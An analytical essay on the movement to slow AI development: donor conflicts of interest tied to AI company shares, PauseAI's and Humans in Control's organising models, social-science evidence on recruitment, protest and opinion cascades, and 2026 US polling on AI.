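Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though the pledges are not legally binding. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. In September 2026, Stan reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies listed their shares. Berger compared this to four or five Gates Foundations. Anthropic had listed by late November. Berger's estimate comes from a model and covers giving to every cause, so AI safety might receive only a small part of it.

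Groups that want slower AI would be asking for money whose value depends partly on AI companies growing quickly. Stan argued that independent scrutiny of the industry was coming to depend on the industry's share prices. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, written in October 2026 for a strategy summit, Chen suspected that much of the wealth of two longer-standing donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, was also dependent on AI. Both were early investors in Anthropic.

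Donors who own AI shares face the greatest conflict of interest over the campaigns most likely to succeed. In an example with invented numbers, someone who owns $100 million of AI shares gives $1 million to a campaign. The gift raises the chance of a slowdown by one percentage point, and a slowdown would halve the value of the shares. The expected loss on the shares is $500,000 (1% of $50 million), so the gift costs the donor $1.5 million in total. If the gift raised the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the expected loss would be $5,000.

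If a donor already planned to give the shares away, that loss would fall on the other causes the money was meant for, not on the donor. This gives grantmakers a respectable argument against funding a slowdown, because they can say it would reduce future grants for malaria programmes or safety research. Some employees also have a less selfish worry. One person who commented on Chen's questions said Anthropic employees seemed to think that if AI slowed down, the whole economy would go down with it. The commenter did not know whether they were right.

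### Rules about whose money to take

Humans in Control accepts gifts from employees of frontier AI companies but refuses them from founders and top executives. The distinction makes sense because executives decide how fast a company develops AI and how it lobbies. A large gift from one of them could give the company influence over its critics. Employees sometimes oppose their executives. Curi reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future partly because of a revolt inside the company.

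The rule makes it harder for a chief executive to buy influence, and it spares the group embarrassing publicity. It does less to reduce dependence on AI wealth. An engineer with shares in Anthropic loses money in a slowdown just as a founder does, and a group that relied on 50 such engineers would lose most of its income if the share price collapsed. The short version of the rule that Humans in Control has announced also doesn't mention outside investors, or foundations that pass on a founder's money. Limiting the proportion of income that comes from AI wealth would address the dependence more directly, but a small group would have to turn away donors it can hardly replace.

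### Paying for groups before a crash

AI companies' share prices could fall for reasons unrelated to campaigning. Chen asked how likely it was that Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals would lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent got an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. A funder with half its assets in those companies would lose 40% of its wealth if their value fell by 80%.

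Another comment on Chen's questions was that this might not matter much, because donations would do less good if AI had stalled. If the money for building superintelligence runs out, the danger may lessen for a while. But a crash would also weaken the companies politically, which could give campaigners their best chance to win lasting rules, and donors might then have little left to give.

During the US tariff rises of 2025, one writer proposed funding many groups before a crash. Donors would give seed money to organisations already resisting AI companies, so that more of their staff could work full-time, and pay experienced organisers to coach them. Suggested recipients included voice actors, tech workers, investigators and Christian groups, as well as PauseAI and Stop AI. At the first signs of a crash, donors would give more and the groups would step up their campaigns. The writer also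 favoured giving without conditions, because many of these groups distrust money from tech donors and expect it to come with demands.

The forecast behind the proposal has not held up. The writer thought a crash might be imminent because AI models were barely improving, but they kept improving and Anthropic went public. The argument about timing still holds, because donations that depend on AI shares will be scarcest after those shares fall.

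By PauseAI's figures, $3 million would keep ten organisations like it running for a year, or almost pay for one at its most ambitious level. Funding ten makes it more likely that one will suit whatever crisis arrives, but each would start with little more than a core staff.

Donors can also sell some of their AI shares early and hold the proceeds as cash, which protects the money before they have chosen which groups to fund. One reader of Todd's article reported selling $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than planned so they could donate quickly. If the shares keep rising, selling early will have reduced the money available for grants.

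## Recruiting and organising members

PauseAI attracts more applicants than it can train, and people who only join a mailing list put little pressure on politicians. Groups like PauseAI therefore try to turn some newcomers into organisers who can run a local group and recruit others without much supervision.

### From first contact to leading a group

Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who came to believe that AI could wipe out humanity within two years. She put her degree on hold and volunteered with PauseAI, where she has handed out leaflets, organised media campaigns and given public talks. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI might soon cause human extinction. Rehman helped organise an emergency protest in response.

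Few people will give up that much, so chapters start most newcomers on something smaller. One of the founders of PauseAI Australia, commenting under the essay by da Rui and Fournes, recalled spending about six hours on a first email to a politician and being "woeful" at the first meeting. The chapter now gives new volunteers sample emails and tells them the main point is to make contact at all. An experienced volunteer can come to the first meeting, talk it over afterwards, or go in the newcomer's place. A Tasmanian member wrote one letter to an MP, was offered a meeting, and sent a colleague.

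Da Rui and Fournes think people stay when they have their own clearly bounded piece of work and leave each meeting more capable and better connected. PauseAI UK has built an online platform on this principle, where volunteers claim tasks that fit their skills, location and free time. Da Rui and Fournes say people who join this way tend to stay, but give no figures.

Volunteers who want to do more can attend PauseCon, PauseAI's training conference. About 80 people from fifteen countries attended the one in Brussels in February 2026. Within weeks, some of them had founded PauseAI Belgium, and others had started a group of volunteer lawyers to explore suing governments for negligence over AI. Those are good results for one weekend, though people who travel abroad for an activist conference are probably already the keenest, and some would have started something anyway.

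PauseAI Germany has a routine for the last step, when a volunteer starts to lead others. A possible leader emerges among the existing volunteers, or the chapter finds one through local effective altruism and AI safety groups. A full-time volunteer then plans a first event with the local people, helps them advertise it and travels to their city. The new group then joins a monthly call with the other local groups. The national chapter suggests meeting topics and tries to keep the group going if its leader leaves. Early on, some PauseAI groups ended because one or two people got busy or moved away, and da Rui and Fournes describe growth in that period as "a bit of a random walk".

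### Who turns up

PauseAI wants its volunteers to recruit people they already know, partly because of a study of the American civil rights movement. In 1964, civil rights groups recruited mostly white students from northern colleges to spend the summer in Mississippi, registering Black voters and teaching in temporary schools. White supremacists murdered three of the project's workers that June. *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (McAdam, 1986) uses the original application forms to compare 720 people who went with 239 who applied but withdrew.

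The applicants who went and those who did not both believed strongly in the cause, so conviction did little to explain who went. Those who went had more experience of civil rights work, belonged to more organisations and, above all, knew more of the other participants. McAdam could trace these friendships because applicants had listed on their forms the people they wanted the project to keep informed.

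Everyone in the study had already applied, and conviction may well decide who applies, so the study does not show that conviction is unimportant in general. PauseAI has a similar problem to the one McAdam studied, because it has plenty of applicants and needs to know which of them will act. His results suggest introducing new applicants to existing members quickly, before sending them more arguments about AI. The comparison is limited because writing to an MP is much safer than going to Mississippi in 1964. Applicants with friends in the project may also have differed from the others in ways the forms did not record.

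Friends can also discourage people from joining. McAdam returned to the same data with Ronnelle Paulsen in 1993, and da Rui and Fournes take from their work that joining depends on the balance between ties that support it and ties that oppose it. For example, someone may have one friend in PauseAI and ten colleagues who find the subject embarrassing. This is one reason PauseAI tries to look respectable and values local groups where worrying about AI is ordinary.

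### Hearing it more than once

People can learn a piece of news from a single contact, but they usually join a protest or take an unpopular position in public only after several of their contacts have done so. Researchers call behaviour that spreads this way a complex contagion.

The sociologist Damon Centola published an experiment in 2010 on how the structure of a network affects the spread of behaviour, and developed the work in his book *How Behavior Spreads* (2018). He placed 1,528 people in anonymous online networks and gave each of them several "health buddies". In some networks, a person's buddies were also connected to one another. In others, he rewired the links at random, which let news reach distant parts of the network in fewer steps but made a person less likely to hear from two buddies in quick succession. Participants received a message whenever a buddy registered for a health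 forum. About 54% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38% in the random ones, and registration spread about four times as fast. Receiving a second message made people noticeably more likely to register.

A campaign may recruit more members by concentrating its effort in one place when people need encouragement to join. Suppose an organiser has time to talk to 20 people. If they all work in one hospital, each may hear about the campaign again from several of the others. If they work in 20 different offices, each hears about it once and then goes back to colleagues who have never heard of it. Spreading the conversations across offices is better for publicising a petition.

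Da Rui and Fournes go further and say that the repeated contact has to come from *trusted* people. The experiment cannot establish that, because the buddies were strangers and registering for a forum required almost no commitment. Trust probably matters more as the commitment grows, and McAdam's study suggests the same, but neither study tested trust and level of commitment together.

### Mobilising and organising

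Political scientists distinguish between mobilising people, which means getting as many as possible to do something once, and organising them, which means developing their ability to lead. For example, a group is mobilising when it emails a petition to 50,000 people, and organising when it teaches one of the signatories to run a meeting.

In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), Hahrie Han compared mobilising and organising in two national associations in the United States, one of environmentalists and one of doctors. She paired local chapters that were in similar circumstances but had very different levels of activism. The less active chapters often relied on a few expert volunteers who did most of the work. The most active ones mobilised large numbers of people and also organised them. They gave members shared responsibility, made their work depend on one another's, and coached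 some of them to become leaders.

Han could not assign chapters to one method or the other, so some may have organised well because they already had unusually good volunteers. Still, pairing the chapters makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to the kind of place each was in. Her findings also don't support giving up mass emails. PauseAI combines them with organising, and its Activoice software lets a supporter send a personalised message to a representative in under a minute. Its first coordinated campaign, timed for the AI summit in India, involved twelve chapters and produced thousands of emails in fourteen countries.

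### The federation and the snowflake

PauseAI calls its approach recursive organising. Organisers train other organisers, who train more, so that growth doesn't depend on how many people the central team can hire. A chapter leader is supposed to teach others to do the work and then help the best of them lead. Da Rui and Fournes trace the idea to Ella Baker, who built parts of the US civil rights movement this way.

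PauseAI's chapters form a federation. Each adopts PauseAI's mission, values, public positions and code of conduct, but makes nearly all other decisions itself. In return, it gets training, shared software and a licence to use the PauseAI name, which the global team can revoke. Chapters can also copy one another's experiments. For example, PauseAI France ran a campaign around the G7 summit and turned it into a kit for other chapters. It has also launched ten local groups since December 2025.

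Humans in Control uses a "snowflake" organising model. Its employees find volunteers who could lead and train them, and each of these leaders then builds a team of further volunteers. It is concentrating on states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, where a modest number of volunteers can get a candidate's attention, and it runs a remote programme for people elsewhere. It asks volunteers to give time regularly, and it gives new ones defined jobs, such as hosting a presentation on AI risk in their town.

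Both models increase the number of leaders, but they differ mainly in where decisions are made. A snowflake suits one country with one electoral calendar, because staff can focus every team on the same candidates in the same month. PauseAI's chapters deal with different parliaments and languages, and a central office would make poor decisions for most of them. The federation gives the global team less control, however. PauseAI France has its own members and payroll, so the global team's main threat is to take away the PauseAI name. The snowflake depends more on its paid staff, and losing them could cut the team leaders off from one another.

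Neither Humans in Control nor PauseAI has much of a record yet. Humans in Control says people have been willing to take part, but it is too early to tell whether they will stay, take on real responsibility and build teams that keep going without close direction from staff. These are good tests for PauseAI too.

### When a network grows and when it shrinks

A network that trains organisers to train other organisers can grow rapidly or slowly shrink. In the following example, which uses invented rates, a network starts with 100 organisers, who each recruit two volunteers every quarter. Some volunteers become organisers, and some existing organisers drop out.

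| Scenario | Volunteers who become organisers | Organisers who drop out each quarter | Net change each quarter | Organisers after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10% | 15% | +5% | 148 |
| High dropout | 10% | 25% | −5% | 66 |
| Better training | 20% | 15% | +25% | 596 |

In the steady scenario, each organiser recruits two volunteers a quarter, and 10% of those volunteers become organisers, which adds 0.2 new organisers for each existing one. In the same quarter 15% of organisers drop out, so the network grows by 5%. It will grow whenever the number of volunteers each organiser recruits, multiplied by the share who become organisers, is larger than the dropout rate.

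The network grows only if the average organiser leaves more than one successor. With 15% dropping out each quarter, the average organiser stays for 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7 quarters, and leaves 1.3 successors. With 25% dropping out, the average organiser stays for four quarters and leaves only 0.8 successors, so the network shrinks even though everybody in it is still recruiting. If the share of volunteers who become organisers doubles, the network with 15% dropout has 2.7 successors per organiser and grows by 25% a quarter. No network can keep growing at that rate, because it eventually runs out of people to recruit, but da Rui and Fournes think PauseAI is far from that point.

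Publicity can hide a decline. PauseAI gets 200 applicants a month, or 600 a quarter. If 2% of them became organisers without anyone in the network recruiting them, the high-dropout scenario would gain 12 organisers a quarter. After two years that network would have 147 organisers, about as many as the steady one. But it would level off at 240, and it would start to shrink as soon as the applications stopped.

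A rising headcount can't show whether recursive organising works. To find out, the group would have to record who recruited each organiser and how long each organiser stayed. PauseAI had no way of counting participants until its first Activoice campaign, and it was still setting up a database of contacts in mid-2026. Its numbers of chapters and applicants are encouraging, but they would look much the same whether or not recursive organising was working.

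*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and of Coxon's warning. Joseph Miller, the group's director, said the campaign had grown steadily for three years "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed". Two months later, PauseAI UK's next big march drew 1,000 people at most. Even if only 20,000 had signed up and every marcher was one of them, at least 95% of the new supporters did not march. This is not a failing, since many of them live far from London and signing up takes only a minute, but it shows how much organising remains after a successful week of mobilising.

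### Marches as a signal

Politicians learn more from a march than from a petition, because marching takes more effort than signing. Someone who gives up a Saturday to walk through London in November probably cares about the issue, and probably knows others who care but stayed at home.

Politicians also consider who is marching. In a model by the political scientist Susanne Lohmann (1993), a leader learns from the size of a protest but discounts people with extreme views, who would have come whatever the government did. The leader learns more from moderates, who protest only when something has begun to bother them. If the model is right, PauseAI gains more from bringing 100 nurses and accountants with moderate views to a protest than from bringing 100 people who have attended every one since 2023.

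PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023, attracted a handful of people. Foot reports that only Miller and the organiser attended its first British protest, held that year outside Google DeepMind's London office. The London march on 28 February 2026 was far larger. In a press release, PauseAI (2026) put attendance at more than 300, while a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered "thousands". The lower figure is more credible, since organisers have little reason to undercount their own march. American crowds have been of a similar size, with Sloan (2026) putting a San Francisco march that July in the "low hundreds".

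On 21 November 2026, PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, put the crowd at about 1,000, most of them young. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gave a similar number and reported that PauseAI had called it its largest rally. Both articles appeared in minor outlets. The best-established outlet to cover the march, Turkey's state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reported only "hundreds" in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, so the figure of 1,000 is unconfirmed. If it is roughly right, attendance tripled in nine months, but most of those months came before the surge in September, so the two marches are weak evidence of a trend.

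### Does protest change anything?

It is hard to tell whether protests cause political change, because they tend to be largest where opinion is already moving. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rainfall to get around this problem. The conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the US on 15 April 2009, the day tax returns were due. The paper compared places where it rained that day with places where it stayed dry, after allowing for how likely rain was in each place at that time of year. Rain on that particular day had nothing to do with local politics, so later differences between wet and dry places probably came from the size of the rallies.

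Where the weather was good, more people attended Tea Party rallies and the local movement was stronger afterwards. Support for the Tea Party's positions rose, Republicans won more votes in the 2010 congressional elections, and members of Congress from these places voted more conservatively. Each additional protester led to well over one additional Republican vote, so the rallies must have influenced people who did not attend. The most likely explanation is that some of those who came on a dry day went on to organise and persuade their neighbours.

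This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of places with and without protests, although it depends on the rain having affected later politics only through the rallies. It supports PauseAI's belief that a march can build a movement as well as display one. Applying it to AI takes some caution, because the Tea Party rallied in hundreds of places on the same day, with help from sympathetic broadcasters, and had a major party to vote for. PauseAI UK has marched in one city at a time and has no such party. Irreplaceable's October walkout in 50 cities and campuses was closer to the Tea Party's format, though far smaller. The study also compares larger rallies with smaller ones, so it cannot show whether a few hundred people are enough to start the process.

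### What the new members want

A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI. This is one organiser's impression, but it is plausible given how these groups recruit. PauseAI's second coordinated campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", deliberately uses worries about employment to start a conversation about catastrophe. Humans in Control also starts with job losses, surveillance and child safety, and it lists as one of its risks that people may care about these harms without wanting to organise around loss of control.

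Members who join mainly for other reasons, such as protecting their jobs, still count when a politician asks how many constituents are worried about AI. But they bring a risk of message drift, in which a group gradually moves away from its original demand. If half the members mainly want job protection, a government could satisfy them with a retraining scheme and do nothing about the development of superintelligence. The group would then lose half its members without having slowed AI development. In a chapter that chooses its campaigns by vote, a small change in membership could also replace the demand for a pause with a more popular one.

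The February march shows how hard it can be to tell what a crowd wants. PauseAI organised it with Pull The Plug, a group concerned with AI's present effects. Da Rui and Fournes report that at an assembly afterwards, people who had come because of current harms settled on a pause of their own accord. That is encouraging, but the account comes from the organisers, and those who stayed for the assembly may not have been typical of the marchers. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the invitation to a march it held with Extinction Rebellion on 5 December, Pull The Plug complains of misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and data centres, but does not mention extinction or a pause.

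The Australian director says the chapter keeps its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction, and returns to that subject when somebody raises data centres. A technical safety researcher replied that this was "quite different" from what they had seen of PauseAI in Britain, and suggested that the Australians advise the British chapter. The Australians agreed to raise it with the other chapters. One reader's impression does not show that the British chapter has drifted, but PauseAI says it is looking for early warnings of this sort.

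### PauseAI's safeguards

Da Rui and Fournes think the movement could fail in five ways, including drift. They give a warning sign and a planned response for each.

| Failure | Warning sign | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| People think a pause would hand victory to China | Supporters of the race quote PauseAI's own material | Ask only for an international treaty, and build a presence in Asia |
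| People see members as enemies of technology | The press calls them Luddites, or supporters call themselves anti-tech | Make a positive demand, and stay apart from general anti-AI campaigns |
| Drift or capture | Chapters depart from the core values, or outsiders join in order to change them | Charter, revocable licence, code of conduct and approved materials |
| Association with violence | A faction in or near PauseAI advocates or uses it | Publicly disown the faction and refuse any alliance |
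| PauseAI takes money from better projects | Its donations come from the same donors who fund other valuable work | Find new donors, and if necessary scale back or merge |

Da Rui and Fournes consider all five reversible, but they warn that an association with violence would be catastrophic if PauseAI were slow to respond. The plan against Luddism conflicts somewhat with recruiting. General anti-AI sentiment seems to bring in many of PauseAI's members, and its largest march before November had a co-organiser devoted to present-day harms.

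PauseAI relies mostly on its federation's rules to prevent drift from its mission. Every member signs the code of conduct. Local groups pass press enquiries to their national chapter, which forwards important ones to the global communications director. The global team can withdraw the licence of a chapter that abandons the mission.

These rules have barely been tested. PauseAI wrote the charter after its change of leadership in December 2025, and by then chapters had already planned most of the protests and conferences of early 2026. Da Rui and Fournes describe no case of the global team revoking a licence. In mid-2026 the team did not yet fully control the web domains and social media accounts that chapters use, so a chapter that broke away might have lost the name but kept its followers.

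There is some evidence that informal checks work. An Australian volunteer suggested publishing guidelines for ethical investment that would consider how much a company adds to catastrophic risk. When a colleague raised the idea with representatives of other chapters, one who had worked on climate change warned within minutes that companies could exploit it, and gave examples from greenwashing. However, catching a bad idea in a small meeting of experienced people is much easier than doing so while absorbing tens of thousands of strangers.

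The name is also hard to protect. A licence that controls a small chapter is little help when PauseAI US, the best-known American group with the same name, has its own leadership. One reader of the appeal argued that the public will credit or blame each organisation for what the other does, however often they say they are distinct. Another refuses to donate to either, partly because of how the director of PauseAI US criticises people on social media. Some readers defended her, and one of her employees said that the group's top priority was arranging for volunteers to meet congressional offices.

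## Spreading the idea that AI should slow down

Many more people think AI is advancing too fast than have ever joined a march about it. Wiblin wants people who are already worried to speak up, so that their friends care more and politicians notice. This advice would have sounded strange in 2022, when Grace kept hearing that it was practically impossible to convince AI professors of the danger, "let alone any real fraction of humanity".

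### What makes an idea travel

An idea spreads when people who hear it repeat it, so it has to be easy to remember and worth bringing up. "Freeze AI Now" takes a second to say, but the argument that a joint slowdown works best if careful companies keep their lead takes several minutes, and few listeners could repeat it accurately.

Emotion also affects what people share. In *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman analysed almost 7,000 New York Times articles to see which ones readers emailed most. Readers were more likely to email articles that provoked awe, anger or anxiety, and less likely to email sad ones. A warning about AI may therefore spread further if it alarms people than if it leaves them resigned. However, emailing an article takes much less commitment than joining a campaign.

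Repeating the idea only affects AI development if it reaches a decision-maker, and Wiblin mostly has the US government in mind. By Wiblin's account, only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and the machines they need come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. A government that made stopping the race its top priority could therefore do so with little difficulty. If that is right, the hard part is making AI the government's top priority, or at least its second or third.

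### How many people agree

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Asked about the speed of AI development, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% chose "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans.

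Other September polls found even larger majorities for caution. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, 76% prioritised safety when it came to AI and 12% prioritised innovation. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

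None of these questions mentions a pause, and respondents give up nothing by choosing safety over innovation. Quinnipiac's question comes closest to specifying what they would give up. Wiblin writes that large majorities want more careful development even if it reduces America's lead over China. The AP-NORC figures support this, since about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important government priority, while slightly under half said so of competing with China. But respondents rated these goals separately, and someone who rates control highly may still object to a particular law that would help a Chinese company.

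Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that fears about AI suddenly became public only days before the mid-September polls, after people inside Anthropic warned of catastrophe. Some of the concern in those polls may fade as news coverage does.

Many of these opinions are probably also weakly held. The AP-NORC poll found that 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and 31% approved. Less than two weeks earlier, *Trump and AI* found that 52% disapproved, 19% approved and 29% were "not sure". Among Republicans, 42% were not sure. The two polls sampled different populations, but the "not sure" option probably explains much of the gap. People who take a side only when a pollster presses them are unlikely to change their vote over AI.

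The YouGov article *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also suggests that agreement that AI is moving too fast is broader than alarm about its risks. In its September poll, 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, but only 29% of Republicans did. That is little more than half the share of Republicans who told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast.

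### How many people put it first

AI scores much lower when pollsters ask what will decide people's votes. Of the 2026 figures below, the first two are from EconoTimes and the third is from Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff.

| Poll | Who answered | What they rated | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | 1,119 adults | Among the most important issues for their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
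| Gallup, 1–19 October | Registered voters | Extremely important to their vote for Congress | 30% (data centre construction) | Iran, 47% |
| Punchbowl News, April | Senior congressional staff | What voters' top three issues would be | 6% (AI or data centres) | Cost of living, 93% |

The 35% does not mean that a third of Americans put AI in their top three, because people could name several issues. EconoTimes' figures for the economy, the cost of living, health care, Iran and AI add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three of those five alone. Somebody who included AI may have cared about it least. Pew's question has the same limitation. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that 84% of registered voters considered the economy "very important" to their vote, but voters could say that about any number of issues.

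The staff survey was a stricter test because it allowed only three choices. However, it measured what staff believed about voters, and they answered five months before the September warnings. Their 6% could be an accurate guess or a sign that politicians underestimate public concern. Either way, a legislator whose staff think this has little reason to take on a rich industry. The economy, health care and the Iran war were still voters' top priorities in Gallup's polling by late October, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

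Voters have not firmly linked the issue to a party either. In July the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. In a New York Times/Siena poll that month, the Republicans led 42% to 40%, which Rothschild notes was within the margin of error. Campaigners can therefore recruit supporters of both parties, but voters worried about AI don't know which party to reward.

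Climate campaigners have faced the same gap for years. The Nation (2025) reported that 74% of Americans supported stronger climate action, but far fewer were greatly worried about climate change. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate, told the magazine that supporting action and prioritising it are very different. He referred to the "issue public", political scientists' term for the fairly small group who care intensely about an issue.

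People who care strongly about an issue can matter without being a majority. In a district where 300,000 people vote, 1% is 3,000 people, which is three times the size of PauseAI UK's largest march and could decide a close race. Of every 100 people, 64 think AI is moving too fast. Persuading one of those 64 to vote on the issue might do more for a slowdown than persuading six more people to agree with them.

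More news coverage may not be enough to produce such people. *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* (Simon, 2026) found that AI appeared in about 10% of all stories and climate change in about 2%, across more than 1,600 English-language outlets from January 2025 to June 2026. The count includes any story that mentions AI, so a phone review that mentions it counts as much as a warning about extinction.

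### Why people keep quiet, and how that can change

People sometimes hide a view because they think few others share it. If everyone waits for someone else to speak, a group can stay silent even though most of its members agree. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, describes how such silences break. In his model, which he illustrated mainly with a riot, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

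Suppose ten legislators privately favour a pause. One with a threshold of zero will say so without waiting for anyone else, and one with a threshold of three will wait until three colleagues have spoken. The table compares three such groups, using invented thresholds.

| Thresholds | What happens | Legislators who speak |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Each new speaker brings in the next | 10 |
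| 0, **2**, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | One speaks and nobody follows | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | Two speak and the rest soon follow | 10 |

The first two groups differ by only one legislator, and only slightly. The average threshold rises from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number who speak falls from ten to one. A private survey would find all ten legislators in favour in both groups. A campaigner facing the second group would gain more by persuading the right person to speak second than by making any of the last six a little braver.

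The third group depends less on any one person. If one of the two who speak first stayed silent, the other nine would still speak. A campaign usually doesn't know anyone's threshold, so it should look for several early speakers instead of relying on one celebrity.

False impressions of public opinion can also stop a cascade. If each legislator in the first group saw one fewer supporter than there really was, the second legislator would see no supporters and keep quiet. Wiblin says somebody is funding networks of automated accounts on X to make it look as if most people want to speed up the AI race. Wiblin doesn't know who is responsible and is only guessing that the tactic works, but wants ordinary people to respond by posting their real opinions. Many people would have to do this, because there are too few AI specialists to show what the public thinks.

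The economist Timur Kuran used a similar theory to explain why almost nobody foresaw the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe. People had hidden their opposition, so neither governments nor dissidents knew how little it would take to bring it out. The theory is hard to test, because nobody can observe thresholds beforehand and anyone can claim after a surprise that people had been hiding their views. Campaigners can also use it to excuse failure, since a movement that has achieved nothing can always claim to be close to a cascade.

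Most people freely tell pollsters that they are concerned about AI. People are more likely to hide their concern where they could be penalised for speaking up, such as in a legislature or an AI company. Wiblin thinks a cascade is already under way among the public as more people speak up, and that one medium-sized country could start another among governments by declaring an emergency. The polls are consistent with a cascade among the public, but also with the simpler explanation that alarming news worried many people at once.

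### Which messages and messengers persuade

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction or about jobs and children. One objection to talking about extinction is that it distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

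This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. Paying attention to extinction does not seem to reduce a person's attention to present harms. But the experiments could not show whether a legislature with time for only one AI bill would neglect those harms, and reading headlines in a survey is unlike being exposed to months of campaigning.

Hoes and Gilardi also found that people were already much more concerned about the immediate harms. A campaign about jobs would therefore start with a more sympathetic audience, as Irreplaceable and Humans in Control have assumed. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, and described a future of self-driving trucks running day and night. But the best message for attracting Theusch may be a poor one for slowing AI, because he might be satisfied with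 a ban on driverless trucks, which would have little effect on the development of superintelligence.

In the AP-NORC poll, Americans were about as likely to want the government to prioritise protecting workers as keeping AI under human control. Campaigners who want to keep the focus on dangerous AI may therefore do better to start with human control than with extinction. Human control is closer to their aims than job protection is, and Democrats and Republicans support it in similar numbers. Campaigners can also start with holding companies accountable, though a company can accept liability for damage and keep developing AI just as fast.

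The best messenger depends on the audience. *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (Goldberg et al., 2021) describes a month-long field experiment in two competitive congressional districts. The researchers showed residents online videos of conservative and religious speakers and surveyed 1,600 people. Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, caused by humans and harmful rose by several percentage points. The experiment did not compare these speakers with liberal ones, so it shows that the approach can work but does not prove that the speakers' politics were the reason.

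Insiders at AI companies have more expertise than any other messenger, but many people suspect their motives. One forum writer who followed the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic found many people calling it a scheme to promote the company's share listing or to win regulations that suit large companies. The writer thought there were too many such comments to answer individually, and proposed that safety advocates demand something that would plainly hurt the companies, such as a law making them sell AI close to cost if they trained it on unlicensed copyrighted work. This demand has little to do with the risk of losing control of AI, but it would be hard to mistake for marketing.

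The effect of a persuasive message may not last. In an experiment during the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly varied the timing and volume of television advertisements in different parts of the state. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week, so a campaign that ends a month before a vote may have no effect on it. Opinions about AI may be more durable, because people keep seeing the subject in the news. Still, a message is most useful if it quickly leads people to something more lasting, such as a local group.

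### The book, the statement and the videos

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It became a New York Times bestseller, and its title gave campaigners a six-word summary of the argument. The sales show that a major publisher could sell the idea to the general public, which many people had doubted in 2022. But sales don't measure how many minds the book changed, because people who were already worried were the most likely to buy it.

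A month later, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, but no government imposed the prohibition. The clearest change was in who had publicly taken a side. Conservatives who were nervous about agreeing with scientists could now point to Bannon, and liberals could point to many other signatories. In Granovetter's terms, this may have taken some people past their thresholds for speaking out, although nobody can tell from the signatures who would have spoken anyway.

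In Simon's figures, AI's share of news coverage stayed around 10% throughout the months before and after both events. Neither the book nor the statement seems to have increased the total amount of AI news for long. They may have changed what the stories were about, which a count of mentions does not measure.

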